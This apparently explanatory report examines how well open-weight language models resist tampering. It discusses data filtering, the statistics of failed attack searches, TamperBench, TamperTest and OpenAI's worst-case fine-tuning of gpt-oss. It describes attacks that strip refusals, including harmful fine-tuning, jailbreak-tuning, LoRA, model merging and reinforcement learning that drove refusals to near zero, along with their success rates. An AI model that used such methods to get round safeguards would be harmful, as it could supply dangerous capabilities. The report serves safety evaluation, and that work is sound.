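The filtered model's resistance to attacks costing between $100 and $4,000 is unknown. A strong attacker would not need all the data the filter removed, since more than half of the flagged documents in the researchers' own test were irrelevant. The relevant data may still be hard to get. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for creating the WMDP datasets and tests, which cover fairly harmless material, and expect collecting truly dangerous data to take more expertise. Data can therefore cost an attacker far more than computation, at least until someone shares it.

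Whatever weights the developer releases, an attacker who has the missing data and enough compute can train the capability into the model. The filtered model can still learn, as any useful model can, so the attacker only has to carry out the part of pretraining that the developer skipped. To prevent that, the developer would have to make the model hard to train, and defenses of that kind depend on the attacker's training procedure.

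Filtering training data is most valuable against people who can't get the removed material themselves. Someone who already has full instructions and understands them has little need for the model. Filtering works less well against someone who has the right documents but can't understand them, because a filtered model can explain a text it never saw in training.

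## What a tamper-resistance test can establish

A developer who has filtered, unlearned or locked a model still has to decide whether to publish it. Nobody has a robust certificate for a full-sized language model, so the evidence is usually a list of attempted attacks. If they all failed, the list supports a claim only about the procedures the testers tried and the effort they put into tuning them.

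Simple arithmetic shows how much the effort matters. Suppose that a fraction p of an attack's possible settings would succeed, and that testers try n settings at random. The probability that they miss every successful one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of an attack's possible settings defeat a defense, five random trials will all fail 77% of the time, and 40 will all fail 13% of the time. Forty failures are therefore good evidence that fewer than about 7% of the settings work, but even if only 3% work, an attacker who runs 100 trials has a 95% chance of finding one. These estimates apply only to the range of settings the testers sampled from, so 40 failed trials with different AdamW learning rates are not evidence that the defense resists model merging.

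### Stating a claim of resistance

A claim that other people can check names the attack family, the budget, the preparation the testers allowed, and the general ability a tampered model must keep. An invented example:

*In 240 runs of full fine-tuning and LoRA, with three optimizers and at most 2,000 steps per run, no model scored above 35% on WMDP-Bio while keeping at least 90% of the undefended model's MMLU score. The testers could rescale the weights and reset the output layer before training.*

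Without the last sentence, a reader couldn't tell whether a rescaling that takes seconds would undo the result. The MMLU condition uses the undefended model's score as its baseline because a defense may itself ruin the model, and 90% of a ruined model's score is easy to keep.

The result of a test can also depend on who tuned the attacks. Casper and colleagues observe that papers proposing defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while other researchers find that the best methods resist several hundred. A defense's designers have little reason to keep tuning an attack that already fails.

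### The strongest attack and the average

Suppose that a model has a harmfulness score of 0.05 and a general accuracy of 45% at release. Testers run four attacks, with these invented results:

| Attack | Harmfulness afterward | General accuracy afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, constant learning rate | 0.09 | 44% |
| LoRA | 0.12 | 44% |
| Full fine-tuning with a warm-up | 0.83 | 43% |
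| Merging with an undefended model | 0.08 | 42% |

The number to report is 0.83, the harmfulness after the warm-up run, because an attacker needs only that run to get a harmful model with its abilities nearly intact. The average harmfulness across the four attacks is 0.28, but a different model that reached 0.30 under all four would be much safer to release. If the warm-up run had cut general accuracy to 14%, the strongest attack that met the ability condition would have been LoRA, at 0.12.

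The highest attack success rate cannot fall as testers add attacks, so a model can look more resistant because its developer tried fewer. The maximum means little without the number of trials, and a fair comparison of two models requires the same search on each.

### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench this way. For each combination of 21 models and nine attacks, they ran an automated search of 40 trials over the attack's settings, or 7,560 trials in all. They reported the most harmful result that stayed within their 10% limit on lost capability. Two of the nine attacks fine-tune on harmless data, to represent accidental tampering. Another perturbs the model's internal representations without changing its weights.

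The strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models was a version of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak prompt. It reached an average harmfulness of 0.84, compared with 0.82 for full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA, so a well-tuned standard attack came close to the worst case.

Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had defended and released. TAR had the lowest worst-case harmfulness, 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. But it had lost most of its general ability before any attack, scoring about 18% on MMLU-Pro against the undefended model's 45%. Answers in the wrong format explain about 8 points of that loss, and wrong answers explain the rest. CRL, which extends circuit breaking, still scored 45% on MMLU-Pro, but its worst-case harmfulness was 0.87, practically the same as with no defense. It helped against accidents,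 reducing average harmfulness from 0.35 to 0.26.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to three models and measured average harmfulness after the attacks. With Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD, it was within 0.04 of the undefended average on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and Targeted Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing, and average harmfulness was still at least 0.70.

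Some of these defenses had been designed for weaker attackers, so the researchers also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, and tuned two of the defenses against it. Booster then reduced harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but harmfulness on Llama-3-8B was still 0.41. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, harmfulness was 0.82 or higher for every version of both defenses. Whether Booster protects Qwen3-8B therefore depends on the attacker's budget, which any such claim should state.

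TamperBench covers refusals only. It doesn't test whether filtered models can relearn hazardous knowledge, and TAR's best published results concern knowledge rather than refusals. Most of the models have 8 billion weights or fewer, although a smaller search on Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version under the same type of attack.

### Scoring the whole training run

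A test that looks only at the end of an attack can't distinguish a model that gives way at step 50 from one that lasts 400 steps. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore measure the model every 100 steps of a 500-step attack and compute

score at a given step = (1 − accuracy on WMDP-Bio) × general accuracy

General accuracy is the average over MMLU and two other question sets. A model that correctly answers 30% of the hazardous questions and 60% of the general ones scores 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The tamper resistance integral is the area under this score over the whole run, and the published values are on the scale of an average score per step.

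The comparison covered eleven models. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, came first with 0.358. Llama 3 with latent adversarial training, a defense that disturbs the model's activations during training, scored 0.321, and the undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316. With 100 questions per test, a difference of 0.005 is too small to show that the defense helped. TAR came last, with 0.145 in the paper's ranking and 0.161 in its text.

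TAR's safety score averaged 0.917, so the model answered about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly. A model without the knowledge would score about 25% by guessing, so the lower score suggests that this one often failed to give a usable answer at all. Its general accuracy averaged 14.4%. Multiplying the safety score by general accuracy gives a broken model a low overall score, even if its safety score is high.

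The integral is still an average, taken over time instead of over attacks. Suppose model A answers 30% of the hazardous questions up to step 400 and 70% at step 500, while model B answers 40% throughout. Both keep a general accuracy of 60%. Model A's integral is about 0.40 and model B's is 0.36, so A ranks as more resistant, even though an attacker who finishes the run on A gets a model that answers 70% of the hazardous questions. Because an attacker can save the weights at any point and keep the best copy, the worst point in the run matters more than the integral. The integral is a rough measure of delay, which an attacker can overcome by training longer.

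The integral also counts ignorance that no defense produced, so a small model that never learned much biology gets a good safety score without resisting anything. The main comparison used only full fine-tuning with AdamW at one learning rate. Dahlgren and Muhamed report that the integral stayed stable when they varied the attack's settings, but it does not measure resistance to LoRA, merging or a run of several thousand steps.

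### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Academic benchmarks mostly test whether a safeguard survives tampering. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed that the model's refusals would not survive and asked how dangerous it could then become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) simulates an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

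Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests cut the model's refusals to nearly 0% while preserving its general abilities. For biology, the model was then trained with a web browser on a mix of public and internal datasets. For cybersecurity, it was trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string.

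OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, an outside organization, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with browsing. Cybersecurity training helped little. Like o3, the model solved none of the simulated networks without hints, mostly because it managed time poorly and used tools clumsily. Other methods, such as supervised fine-tuning and choosing the best of several attempted actions, added at most four points. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that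 the model had not reached High in either field.

The test by Wallace and colleagues comes closer than most published tests to a properly stated claim, since it specifies the attacker's skills, budget and methods and measures the resulting model's abilities directly. But the range of methods was narrow. Nearly all the effort went into one type of reinforcement learning, and they acknowledge using small datasets and simple tools. They also did not try to restore the biology text that OpenAI had removed or reduced before pretraining. They expected little gain from doing so, because o4-mini, a closed model trained without the same reduction in biology data, did about equally well on biology tests. That is indirect evidence, though, and they list further pretraining as something that might have raised the model's abilities.

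Strictly, simulated tampering gives a lower bound on what an attacker could extract, although the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes it as a way to get tighter upper bounds. The worst case is at least as bad as the model the testers produced, and better data or a better method could produce a worse one. OpenAI's own training methods and a large budget make it more plausible that the testers' model is close to the worst case.

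Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with rival open models without fine-tuning the rivals, so they probably underestimated how capable an attacker could make them. This bias exaggerates any lead gpt-oss had, which strengthens their conclusion that releasing it added little risk.

### How often developers publish such tests

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded families of open language models released in 2025. Only gpt-oss came with a published tampering evaluation, and none of the ten reports mentioned training for tamper resistance. The reports they examined for image and video generators mentioned neither tampering evaluations nor tamper-resistance training. Developers may have run tests they didn't report, as the researchers point out, but outsiders can't assess unpublished results. Casper and colleagues also warn that without common tests, developers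 have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards.

There are signs of change. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports that, before releasing its Inkling models, the company ran a fine-tuning study to elicit worst-case capabilities and four outside organizations also tested the models. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. The Chinese developer Z.AI, whose GLM-4.5 report was among the nine that mentioned no tampering tests, has since co-written the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which calls worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before open release.

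### What failed attacks are worth

Published results support the view that no finite set of tests can show that a safeguard will last. Qi and colleagues overturned published results with small changes to the attacks, and Zloczower and colleagues raised harmfulness in all 72 of their runs by training for longer. Testing every combination of settings would take far too much computation, and Casper and colleagues note that nobody yet knows which combinations are redundant. Some tampering needs no training at all, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out, so even testing every training procedure would miss some attacks.

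Defenders of testing reply that a developer has to choose among imperfect safeguards and needs a way to compare them. Tests are good at identifying defenses that fail badly, but less reliable for ranking the rest. After TamperBench, nobody should rely on Booster or SDD to preserve an open model's refusals against a competent attacker. But TAR, which had the lowest worst-case harmfulness of the defended models in TamperBench, came last in TamperTest, mainly because TamperTest multiplies safety by general ability while TamperBench reports the two separately. A developer has to decide how much lost ability is acceptable before either ranking is useful.

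Tests can also measure friction, meaning the time, money and skill an attack takes. The average across attacks is appropriate for this purpose because it indicates how much searching an attacker would need, as Hossain and colleagues suggest. Wallace and colleagues similarly estimated that the fine-tuned gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts per challenge to reach a 75% success rate on professional-level hacking challenges. That many attempts may be feasible for a well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

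A tamper-resistance test measures the friction faced by the kind of attacker it simulates. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sorts attackers into ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organizations with resources like those of the original developer. A 40-trial search on an 8-billion-weight model is roughly a skilled developer's attack, while OpenAI's test simulated an attacker near the top of this scale. Ordinary users can download a model that a more skilled attacker has modified, so the test has to simulate the strongest attacker who is likely to publish one.
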